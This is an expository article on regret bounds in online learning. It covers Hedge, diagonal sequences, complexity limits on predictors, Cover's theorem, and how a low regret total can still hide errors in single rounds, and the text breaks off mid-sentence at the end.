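# Regret Bounds and Per-Step Prediction on Adversarial Sequences

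## The prediction game and what regret measures

Sequential prediction is the task of guessing each member of a sequence using only the earlier ones, such as predicting tomorrow's rain from the weather record or the next letter of a text from the letters before it. Classical statistics treats the sequence as a sample from a random process and tries to estimate that process. Another tradition, called online learning, prediction with expert advice or individual-sequence prediction, assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from. It may come from a physical process or from an opponent who wants the guesses to fail.

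Without some assumption about the source, no learner can guarantee a small number of errors. A learner can instead guarantee small *regret*, which means that its total loss will not be much worse than that of the best rule, chosen in hindsight, from some fixed collection. Simple algorithms achieve this on every sequence. Small regret does not necessarily mean that the learner will come to predict the sequence, because the guarantee covers only total loss and is relative to the chosen collection of rules. This leaves open what a bound on the total implies about any single outcome.

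The idea of regret originated in statistics and game theory in the 1950s. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best action for the true state of the world. According to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), John Milnor seems to have supplied the word "regret"; Savage thought it "charged with emotion". David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956 and James Hannan's randomised strategy of 1957 extended the idea to repeated games, and Thomas Cover studied arbitrary bit sequences in 1965. Around 1990, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, with Vladimir Vovk and others, brought the subject into machine learning as the problem of weighting the advice of many "experts".

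### Rounds and losses

The outcomes $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are bits here. Each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ runs as follows:

1. The learner, having seen $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, announces a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, its probability that $y_t = 1$. A flat guess is the special case where $p_t$ is 0 or 1.
2. The environment reveals $y_t$.
3. The learner pays a loss $\ell(p_t, y_t)$.

*Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) uses a slightly richer game in which the environment first shows some side information, such as today's air pressure. The game without side information is enough to explain the main ideas.

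Most of the theory uses three losses. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If the learner guesses 1 with probability $p_t$, its expected 0-1 loss is $|p_t - y_t|$, the probability of guessing wrong. The squared loss is $(p_t - y_t)^2$; weather forecasters call its average over rounds the Brier score. The logarithmic loss is minus the log of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. For a forecast of 0.8, the expected 0-1 loss, squared loss and base-2 logarithmic loss are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.32 bits if the outcome is 1, and 0.8, 0.64 and 2.32 bits if it is 0.

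The log loss is unbounded, and a learner that gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite loss. Because the sum of the logs is the log of the product, the total loss is minus the log of the probability that the learner gave to the whole string. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this identity to turn statements about probabilities into statements about regret. A learner that always answers 0.5 gives every string of 1,000 bits probability $2^{-1000}$, so its total loss on each is exactly 1,000 bits.

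### The comparison class

Orabona uses a guessing game to motivate comparing the learner with the best *fixed* rule. Suppose an adversary draws numbers independently from one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner's loss on each guess is its squared error. A player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and have an expected total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The learner's excess over $\sigma^2 T$ is a fair measure of skill because it allows for how noisy the numbers are. The mean is also the fixed guess with the lowest expected loss, so this excess equals the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed guess. That difference can be defined without a distribution, so Orabona uses it as the measure for any sequence.

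In general the comparison class $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of rules, or experts. A rule $h$ makes a prediction $h_t$ in each round, which may depend on past outcomes. Write $L_T$ for the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds and $L_T(h)$ for the total loss of rule $h$ on the same outcomes. The regret is the learner's total minus the lowest total in the class:

$$R_T(\mathcal{H}) = L_T - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L_T(h).$$

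If the learner randomizes, $L_T$ is its expected total loss. A learner has sublinear regret, or is "no-regret", if on every sequence $R_T/T$ goes to zero or below as $T$ grows. The total regret of such a learner can still grow without limit. For example, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 after a million rounds, but only 0.001 per round. Regret can also be negative, because a learner can beat every rule in the class.

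### The sequence 0101...

Suppose the sequence alternates, 0101..., for $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, and the class contains only two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1". Each rule makes exactly 500 errors. A learner that guesses by tossing a fair coin also makes 500 errors in expectation, so its expected regret is zero, even though the alternating pattern is easy to predict.

The rule "predict the opposite of the last bit" makes at most one error, in the first round, when there is no last bit. Adding this rule to the class raises the coin-tosser's regret to about 500, though the coin-tosser's behaviour has not changed. The table gives 0-1 regret for four ways of playing. The copier predicts 0 in the first round and then repeats the last bit.

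| Learner | Errors in 1,000 rounds | Regret against the two constants | Regret with "opposite of the last bit" in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 500 (expected) | 0 | about 500 |
| Always 0 | 500 | 0 | about 500 |
| Copy the last bit | 999 | 499 | about 999 |
| Opposite of the last bit | 0 or 1 | about −500 | 0 |

So a regret figure means very little without its comparison class. A forecaster can guess blindly and still have zero regret against a poor class. The copier's regret of 499 in the third column understates how badly it predicts.

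A learner that responds to the data can, like the coin-tosser, have low regret while predicting poorly in every round. For the squared loss, Orabona analyses the strategy of guessing 0.5 first and then the average of all past outcomes, and proves that its regret against the best constant is at most $4 + 4 \ln T$ on every sequence, or about 32 at 1,000 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds of the alternating sequence, the running average loses about 252.4 and the best constant, 0.5, loses 250, so the regret is about 2.4. Yet the running average misses by half or more in every round, however long the sequence continues, because it guesses exactly 0.5 in odd rounds and below 0.5 in even rounds, when the outcome is 1.

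The proof shows that the strategy works because the best constant in hindsight moves by only about $1/t$ in round $t$, so a learner that predicts the best constant for the previous rounds incurs little extra loss. The strategy does not rely on the future resembling the past. Perdomo and Recht (2025) make the general point in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that guarantees on the realised sequence have nothing to do with the inductive assumption that past rates indicate future ones.

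Adding rules to the class can improve the guarantee, but only up to a point. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for a form of Hedge, a randomised scheme that weights rules by their past performance. With $N$ rules, its expected regret under 0-1 loss is at most $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$, provided that the outcomes do not depend on its coin tosses. With the two constants as the class, this guarantees at most 519 expected errors on the alternating sequence, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding "opposite of the last bit" as a third rule lowers the guarantee to fewer than 25. Admitting every possible string of 1,000 bits as a rule again makes the guarantee worse than tossing a coin. Some string is always perfect, so regret equals the number of errors, but $\ln N$ has grown to 693 and the bound to 589. Someone has to choose the class, and they can use knowledge about the sequence to do so.

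### What to assume about the outcomes

The most favourable assumption is that the data are *realizable*, meaning that some rule in the class fits them exactly or, when the rules give probabilities, is the true source of the data. The alternating sequence is not realizable for the two constant rules, but it becomes realizable once the class includes "opposite of the last bit" with a first guess of 0. Wu and colleagues call the case without any such assumption *agnostic*, and regret was designed for this case.

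When a random source does produce the data, regret can instead be measured against a predictor that knows the source's probabilities and makes the best possible prediction in each round, as Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026) do in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*. This is a much more demanding comparison than a short list of constants. If the source is a machine that alternates, the informed predictor makes no errors and the coin-tosser's regret is 500, regardless of which rules were chosen for comparison.

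It also matters whether the outcomes can react to the learner. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the learner's past behaviour. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, state the difference through the loss function $f_t$ that the learner faces in round $t$, which in general may depend on all its actions $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The adversary is oblivious if the earlier actions make no difference:

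$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}, x_t)$$

for every pair of histories. Against an oblivious adversary, "always 0 would have made 500 errors" is a plain fact about the sequence. Against an adaptive one it may be false, because a learner that had always guessed 0 might have met different bits. The formula for regret ignores this and scores every rule on the outcomes that the learner's own play brought about.

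### Four meanings of "predicts the sequence"

People can mean different things when they say that an agent predicts a sequence, and a regret bound may support one of these claims without settling the others.

The strictest standard requires every prediction from some round $m$ onward to be correct, so the number of errors is finite. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines "learn to predict" this way. Nobody needs to know $m$ or be able to tell when it has passed. On the alternating sequence, "opposite of the last bit" meets this standard from round 2 at the latest.

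A weaker requirement is that the agent's probability of error goes to zero. In Sterkenburg's version, the probability it gives to a 1 tends to 1 on the rounds where a 1 comes and to 0 on the rest. The expected number of errors can still grow without bound. For example, an agent that errs with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ makes about 7.5 errors in expectation over the first 1,000 rounds, and the expected total keeps growing like $\ln T$. If the errors are independent from round to round, the agent errs infinitely often with probability one, so there is no round after which one could stop checking its predictions.

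Successful prediction could instead mean that the agent's probabilities approach those of the true source. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for a source if this happens with probability one when that source generates the data. If the source is deterministic, such as a machine that alternates between 0 and 1, the predictor's probability of error must approach zero. If the source is a fair coin, an agent that always answers 0.5 meets the criterion perfectly but still gets about half the bits wrong, because no agent can do better. The criterion assumes there is a source worth approaching, which the adversarial setting does not provide.

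In the weakest sense, an agent predicts well if it is right about long-run frequencies. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) take weather that alternates between rain and no rain, and compare a forecaster who announces 100% and 0% on the correct days with one who announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, meaning that it rains on a fraction $p$ of the days with forecast $p$ (exactly so over an even number of days). But the first has a Brier score of 0, and the second has a score of 0.25. The second forecaster's failure also shows up on a subset of the days. *On Individual Risk* (2014) points out that the average forecast on the odd days is still 50%, although it rains on all of them.

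A rule can predict the overall frequency of outcomes accurately while getting nearly every individual outcome wrong. Perdomo and Recht derive the copier in the table as a rule for matching the average prediction to the average outcome. They prove that the gap between the two averages is at most $1/T$ on any sequence, which is close to the best possible. Over 1,000 rounds of the alternating sequence, the copier predicts 499 ones where there are 500, an error of 1/1,000, but it is wrong in 999 rounds.

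The coin-tosser has zero regret against the constants and gets the frequency right in expectation, but it fails the other three tests. A richer class does not necessarily close this gap. Sterkenburg considers defining optimal prediction as pooling many predictors and converging to the correct bits on every sequence where at least one of them does, but reports that this definition is too strong and settles for a bound on total log loss.

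## Why regret can stay low on a sequence that cannot be predicted

For any learning algorithm, an adversary who knows how it works can choose outcomes that make it err at least half the time in expectation. The adversary can do much less to raise regret, because the rules in the comparison class tend to predict those outcomes badly too.

### The diagonal sequence

A deterministic predictor is a fixed function $\pi$ from the bits seen so far to the next guess. Anyone who knows the function can run it, see what it will guess, and set the next bit to the opposite:

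$$y_t = 1 - \pi(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The predictor then errs in every round. Logicians call this construction diagonalization, and the resulting bits are the predictor's diagonal sequence. Because $\pi$ is deterministic, even an oblivious adversary can work out the whole sequence beforehand.

The table gives the diagonal sequences of three simple predictors, each of which guesses 0 in the first round. "Majority so far" guesses the more frequent past bit, or 0 if there is a tie.

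| Predictor | Its diagonal sequence | Its errors in 10,000 rounds | Errors of the better constant | Regret against the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority so far | 101010... | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Copy the last bit | 101010... | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Opposite of the last bit | 111111... | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A diagonal sequence is built to defeat one predictor, but others can predict it well. "Opposite of the last bit" makes at most one error on the alternating sequence that defeats the other two predictors, and the sequence of all ones that defeats "opposite of the last bit" is also easy to predict.

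The regret in the last column is never below half the number of rounds. On any sequence of $T$ bits, either "always 0" or "always 1" makes at most $T/2$ errors, while the predictor makes $T$ errors on its diagonal sequence. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) therefore point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that no deterministic predictor can have sublinear regret under 0-1 loss, even against just two constant rules. "Majority so far" is a natural strategy because it always follows the constant with the fewest errors to date, but the adversary makes it switch to the wrong one each time. Under squared loss, a deterministic learner can limit its loss by answering 0.5, but here it must answer 0 or 1.

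### How complex the defeating sequence has to be

A diagonal sequence is not much more complex than the predictor it defeats, so even a good predictor could encounter one. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the diagonal construction against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction. In Sterkenburg's account, Putnam wanted such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can do both, because if a program can run the method, a program can also produce the method's diagonal sequence, which is a computable pattern that the method never detects.

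Legg makes this quantitative with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer, and the complexity $K(\pi)$ of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes its guesses. Changing the computer changes these numbers by at most a constant. To print the diagonal sequence of $\pi$, a program needs the code of $\pi$ and a short loop that runs it, flips the answer, prints the result and repeats. So

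$$K(\omega) \le K(\pi) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ covers the loop and is the same for every predictor. A simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

A predictor must itself be complex to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Suppose a predictor $\pi$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, meaning that it makes only finitely many errors on each. It does not learn its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence has complexity above $n$. But the diagonal sequence has complexity at most $K(\pi) + c$, so $K(\pi)$ must be at least about $n$. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited memory, computing time and data.

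The required length is also nearly sufficient. Legg constructs a predictor of length about $n + 2\log_2 n$ that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It runs all programs of length $n$ or less in parallel and copies the next bit from one whose output has matched the data so far. Some programs stop printing forever, and no general method can tell which ones will. Legg therefore writes into the predictor the number $h$ of short programs that never stop printing. In each round, the predictor waits only until $h$ programs have printed enough bits. The number $h$ takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and the predictor could not learn it by observing the sequence.

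The limit applies only to learning *every* sequence up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can learn individual sequences far more complex than itself. For example, "always 0" learns any sequence that begins with a million patternless bits and continues with zeros forever. There are also single sequences that no short predictor learns. Legg constructs one by taking the diagonal sequence of a program that follows whichever predictor shorter than $n$ bits has made the fewest errors so far. The current leader errs in every round, and since there are finitely many of these predictors, each errs infinitely often.

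Legg's last theorem shows that in any consistent formal system for mathematics, once $n$ is large enough, no predictor can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to $n$, even if it does. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. Specifying $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the program would be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than $n$ bits, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit on $n$ is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

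Solomonoff induction, the mixture of all computable sources, avoids these limits only because no program can compute it.

### What a hidden coin toss changes

Now let the learner randomize, guessing 1 with probability $p_t$. Suppose the adversary knows $p_t$ but must fix $y_t$ before the learner tosses its coin. The adversary's best reply is the bit the learner is less likely to guess, which makes the chance of an error

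$$\max(p_t,\, 1 - p_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So the adversary can still force at least $T/2$ expected errors, and the learner can limit the total to exactly that number by choosing $p_t = 1/2$ in every round. Randomizing halves the expected errors the adversary can force, from one per round to one half.

A fair coin matches the next bit half the time whether that bit is 0 or 1, even if the learner has seen none of the past. The improvement comes from hiding the toss from the adversary, not from knowing what comes next. An adversary who could see the toss would again make the learner wrong in every round.

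Randomizing does not defeat the diagonal argument either. As Legg notes, a program can simulate a probabilistic predictor closely enough to estimate its probabilities and then print the bit it is less likely to guess. On the resulting computable sequence, the predictor's chance of being right is never appreciably above one half. Sterkenburg gives the same construction for log loss, where the learner is scored on the probability it announces rather than on a random guess. If the adversary always picks a bit to which the learner gave probability 0.5 or less, the learner loses at least one bit per round. The computable predictor that fits this sequence loses nothing, so regret against it is at least 10,000 bits after 10,000 rounds. Philip Dawid raised a related difficulty for calibration.

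Randomizing does make a difference, however, when the learner is compared with the two constant rules. A coin-tosser has zero expected regret on a balanced sequence, but on a sequence of all ones it makes $T/2$ errors on average, while "always 1" makes none. To keep regret low on every sequence, the learner has to favour the rule that has done better so far, but shift towards it gradually enough that an adversary gains little by reversing the trend. Hannan's 1957 strategy does this by adding random noise to each rule's past loss and then following the rule with the lowest total. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with uniform noise of a suitable size, its expected regret against $N$ rules is at most $2\sqrt{TN}$, or about 283 for two rules and 10,000 rounds. Hedge, described below, has a considerably smaller bound.

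### Sequences that defeat every fast predictor

An adversary must know which predictor it faces to construct a diagonal sequence that defeats it, whereas pseudorandom sequences defeat a great many predictors at once without being designed against any particular one.

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. The cryptographic definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is polynomial-time, the usual formal meaning of "fast", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this definition is equivalent to requiring that no such algorithm, given the output so far, can predict the next bit with probability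 more than negligibly above one half.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that generators of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist.

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into 10,000 bits. Anyone who has the seed can predict every bit, but a fast learner without it makes about 5,000 errors. The sequence still has a pattern, since a short program prints all of it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because this measure doesn't count the time needed to find that program.

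A predictor with unlimited computing time can find the pattern in a pseudorandom sequence. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can produce the $n$-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of length up to $n$ for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit output by the first program that matches the bits seen so far. Pseudorandom generators run far faster than this limit, so the predictor would eventually predict every further bit of an endless pseudorandom stream correctly. By the hundredth bit, though, it may need around $2^{202}$ steps, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$.

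The same obstacle applies to regret bounds. Suppose the comparison class contains one rule for each of the $2^{256}$ possible seeds. One of these rules is perfect, so regret against the class equals the learner's number of errors. Hedge's guarantee of $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ comes to about 942 errors in 10,000 rounds, far fewer than guessing would produce. But the obvious implementation of Hedge keeps $2^{256}$ weights, and if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can achieve the same result. A practical learner must use a smaller class. Its regret against the two constant rules can be as low as 40 on this sequence, even though it errs on half the bits.

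### How Hedge keeps regret low

Hedge works for any finite set of $N$ rules whose losses lie between 0 and 1. Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss of rule $i$ in round $t$, and $L_{i,t}$ for its total loss over the first $t$ rounds. The learner fixes a positive number $\eta$, the learning rate, and gives every rule an initial weight of 1. Each round has these steps:

1. The learner picks one rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and makes that rule's prediction.
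2. The environment reveals the outcome, which determines the loss of every rule, including those the learner did not pick.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of each rule $i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$.

After $t$ rounds, rule $i$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$. If the class contains only the two constant rules, the probability of guessing 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta d})$, where $d$ is the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far. For $T = 10{,}000$, the $\eta$ recommended below is about 0.0235, so raising $d$ from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.506, and raising it to 100 moves the probability to 0.91.

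The proof, which follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, tracks the total weight $W_t$ of all the rules after round $t$. At the start $W_0 = N$. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best rule after $T$ rounds and $\hat{L}$ the learner's total expected loss. The total weight is at least the weight of the best rule alone, so

$$W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}.$$

The total weight also has an upper limit that depends on the learner's loss. In round $t$ it shrinks by the factor

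$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}},$$

where $q_{i,t}$ is the probability that the learner picks rule $i$. This is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, with $X$ the loss of the randomly picked rule. The average of $X$ itself is the learner's expected loss for the round, $\hat{\ell}_t$. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding says that for any random $X$ between 0 and 1,

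$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{-\eta X} \le e^{-\eta\, \mathbb{E} X + \eta^2/8}.$$

So the total weight shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta \hat{\ell}_t + \eta^2/8}$ in each round. In other words, whenever the learner expects to lose a lot, the total weight must drop a lot. Multiplying over all the rounds gives

$$W_T \le N e^{-\eta \hat{L} + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Putting the two limits on $W_T$ together and taking logarithms yields

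$$\hat{L} - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A large $\eta$ makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which makes them equal and gives

$$\hat{L} - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For two rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 58.9. If the learner does not know $T$ in advance, it can shrink $\eta$ as the game goes on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound for this version that comes to about 118.

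The proof uses the outcomes only through the losses of the rules, so it holds whether or not the outcomes have a pattern. The next table shows what Hedge does over 10,000 rounds when its only rules are the two constants and $\eta$ is set for that length.

| Sequence | Hedge's expected errors | Errors of the better constant | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Alternating | 5,029 | 5,000 | 29 |
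| Alternating for 9,800 rounds, then 200 ones | 4,958 | 4,900 | 58 |
| Fair coin flips, on average | 5,000 | 4,960 | 40 |

On the row of ones, Hedge accumulates regret early, before it has put most of its weight on the better constant. The term $(\ln N)/\eta$ covers this regret. On the alternating sequence, no constant emerges as better, but Hedge keeps shifting its weight slightly towards the bit that has just appeared, and the next bit is the other one. The term $\eta T/8$ covers the resulting regret. The sequence in the third row produces both kinds of regret and comes within one error of the bound.

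The first two rows have almost the same regret, although Hedge makes 30 errors on one and over 5,000 on the other. On the alternating sequence, its chance of erring is 0.5 in every odd round and 0.506 in every even round, so it does slightly worse than random guessing on a very simple pattern. An adversary who knew Hedge's probabilities and always chose the less likely bit would produce a sequence in which each successive pair of bits is 01 or 10, such as this one.

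Other learners that compete with the constants are vulnerable to similar sequences. Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, study a learner that samples an estimate of the frequency of ones from a distribution updated on past bits, and predicts 1 if the estimate exceeds one half. Among sequences with a fixed number of zeros, no more than half the bits, its regret is largest when the bits come in pairs, each 01 or 10, until the zeros run out, and the rest are ones. Its worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as Hedge's does.

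These figures are expectations, and the actual number of errors also depends on the learner's coin tosses. By another bound in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, the number of errors in 10,000 rounds exceeds its expectation by more than 152 with probability at most 1%. So luck with the tosses can change the number of errors by more than the regret.

### Why no learner can do much better

The last row of the table leads to a lower bound on regret for every learner. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, any learner has a one-half chance of guessing the next flip, so it expects 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds. The better constant makes fewer errors because one bit usually appears more often than the other. The number of ones differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average, so the better constant averages about 4,960 errors. Every learner's regret, averaged over all sequences, is therefore about 40, and it must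 be at least that large on some sequence. For $T$ rounds, the average regret approaches $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or about $0.4\sqrt{T}$, as $T$ grows.

This regret arises because the benchmark is whichever constant prediction did best in hindsight, and one of them usually matches more than half of the flips by chance. It does not come from missing a pattern, since coin flips have none.

Larger classes leave more room for luck. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, derive a lower limit by letting $N$ experts predict by independent coin flips. The number of errors each one makes has mean $T/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}/2$. The luckiest of many such experts falls below the mean by about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations, which comes to

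$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2} \cdot \sqrt{2 \ln N} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

This matches Hedge's bound, including the constant, so when both $N$ and $T$ are large, no algorithm can improve on Hedge's worst case by more than a vanishing fraction. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of 186. A learner with that regret on coin-like data would still be guessing, as would all the experts.

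Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain why small regret is possible. Most sequences look random to the learner, but as long as there are not too many experts, these sequences look random to the experts too, so no expert gets far ahead of the learner. When a sequence has a structure that some expert exploits, the learner has to find that expert quickly, and Hedge's weights let it do so.

### Cover's theorem on attainable error rates

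If every learner makes $T/2$ errors on average over all $2^T$ sequences, as the coin-flip argument shows, then a learner that makes fewer than $T/2$ errors on some sequences must make more than $T/2$ on others. This is a stronger result than a limit on regret.

For a fixed deterministic predictor, each outcome sequence produces a pattern of right and wrong guesses, and each such pattern comes from exactly one sequence. Every deterministic predictor, from "always 0" to a complex program, therefore makes $k$ errors on the same number of sequences, and its design determines only which sequences those are. Each predictor is always right on one sequence and always wrong on another, called its diagonal sequence. For $T = 10{,}000$, it makes 4,000 errors or fewer on a share of sequences below $e^{-200}$.

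Randomizing allows finer adjustments. With two rounds, a learner can toss a coin for the first guess and then repeat the first outcome, or toss a coin and then guess the opposite of the first outcome. The expected errors are:

| Sequence | Coin, then repeat | Coin, then opposite | Coin twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 01 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
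| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cover asked in 1965 which error counts a learner can achieve across all binary sequences of length $T$. Let $M(y)$ be the number of errors one is willing to accept on each sequence $y$, and call $M$ stable if changing a single bit of $y$ never changes $M(y)$ by more than 1. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) restate Cover's theorem in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning*. For a stable $M$, some randomized learner makes exactly $M(y)$ errors in expectation on every sequence if and only if the average of $M$ over all $2^T$ sequences is $T/2$.

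The "only if" half is the coin-flip argument. For the other half, Rakhlin and Sridharan construct the learner by working back from the last round, and for bits their argument reduces to a short calculation. Let $\Phi_t$ be the average of $M$ over all the ways the sequence might continue after its first $t$ bits. Before round $t$ the learner works out what $\Phi_t$ would be if the next bit were 0 and if it were 1. Call these values $\Phi_t^0$ and $\Phi_t^1$. The learner then guesses 1 with probability

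$$p_t = \frac{1 + \Phi_t^0 - \Phi_t^1}{2}.$$

Stability keeps this between 0 and 1. Because $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the average of $\Phi_t^0$ and $\Phi_t^1$, the expected error in the round comes out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

whichever bit appears. Adding up the rounds, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $T/2 + \Phi_T - \Phi_0$. Here $\Phi_T$ is $M(y)$ itself and $\Phi_0$ is the average of $M$ over all sequences. If that average is $T/2$, the total is exactly $M(y)$.

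The theorem shows how well a learner can compete with the two constants. Let $M(y)$ be the errors of the better constant plus a fixed number $c$. This is stable, and its average is $T/2$ when $c$ is the average amount by which the better constant's errors fall below $T/2$, which is about 40 for 10,000 rounds. So some learner has a regret of about 40 on every sequence of that length, and no learner can do better in the worst case. A simple way to achieve this is to fill in the rounds after the current one with simulated coin flips, then guess the majority bit among the real past and the simulated future. If 30% of the bits turn out to be ones, this learner makes about 3,040 errors on average, whatever order the ones arrive in. On the alternating sequence it makes about 5,040 on average.

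The regret a learner can guarantee depends on which sequences it is compared with. If the comparison class contains a single fixed sequence, the learner can have zero regret by always predicting that sequence. Its errors on any other sequence equal the number of places where the two differ, which averages $T/2$ over all sequences. When Rakhlin and Sridharan let the comparison class contain every sequence, the regret rises to half an error per round, which is the performance of random guessing. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) likewise finds that, with no assumption about either the source or the comparison class, the best strategy is to give both outcomes equal probability in every round, whatever the data.

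Useful prediction is possible because people rarely need to predict all sequences equally well. Rakhlin and Sridharan mention the "mind-reading machines" that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s to play matching pennies, a game in which the machine tries to predict which of two choices its human opponent will make. By some accounts, the machine was consistently right more than 50% of the time against untrained players. Cover's theorem still applied, so the machine would have averaged 50% against a player who tossed a fair coin. But people who try to produce random bits fall into habits, and the designers built the machine to do well on the sequences such people tend to produce.

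## What a regret bound says about a single round

Regret is a total, and many histories of right and wrong guesses add up to the same total. A learner whose regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 59 loses, on average, at most 0.006 more per round than the best rule in its class, but it may still fail badly in particular rounds. The total can stay low despite such failures if they are rare, or if the learner did much better than the rule in other rounds.

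### Rare errors that never stop

Suppose every outcome is 1, and the learner guesses 1 except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it guesses 0. By round 10,000 it has made 14 errors. "Always 1" makes none, so the learner's regret is 14, well below the upper bound of 59 that Hedge guarantees against the two constant predictions. After $T$ rounds the regret is at most $1 + \log_2 T$, so it is only 20 after a million rounds, and the regret per round goes to zero. But the errors never stop, and anyone who knows the learner's rule can predict exactly when the next one will occur.

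A stricter regret bound still allows infinitely many errors if it grows without limit, however slowly. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) show this by constructing, for any such bound, a learner that satisfies it while making infinitely many errors. They choose a function $L(T)$ that stays below the bound and also grows without limit. The learner makes one error of size $\varepsilon$ each time $L$ reaches another multiple of $\varepsilon$, and otherwise plays perfectly. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $L(T) = \log_2 T$, the errors fall on the powers of two from round 2 onwards. With $L(T) = \log_2 \log_2 T$, they fall in rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, so the learner makes only three errors in the first 10,000 rounds.

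In most problems even the best possible regret bound grows with $T$, so an algorithm can meet an optimal bound and still make infinitely many of the worst possible errors. Dann and colleagues worry about this in medicine, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can produce the same regret.

### Errors offset by an early lead

The other way to hide failures does not require a specially designed learner. One example is Hedge with the two constants as its rules and the learning rate recommended for $T = 10{,}000$ ($\eta \approx 0.0235$), run on 5,000 zeros followed by 5,000 ones.

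| Rounds | Outcome | Hedge's expected errors | Errors of "always 0" | Errors of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 0 | 29.7 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 1 | 4,970.8 | 5,000 | 0 |
| All | | 5,000.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Hedge is wrong in nearly every round of the second half, and its regret is 0.5.

To check the arithmetic, write $g(k) = 1/(1 + e^{\eta k})$ for the probability that Hedge guesses a bit that has appeared $k$ times less often than the other. While the zeros arrive, the ones fall behind by 0, then 1, and eventually 4,999, and Hedge errs whenever it guesses 1. Its expected errors are $g(0) + g(1) + \dots + g(4999)$, which is close to $(\ln 2)/\eta + \tfrac14 = 29.7$. Once the ones start, they are behind by 5,000, then 4,999, and eventually 1, and Hedge errs unless it guesses 1. Its expected errors are now $5{,}000 - g(5000) - g(4999) - \dots - g(1)$. In the sum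 of the two halves nearly everything cancels:

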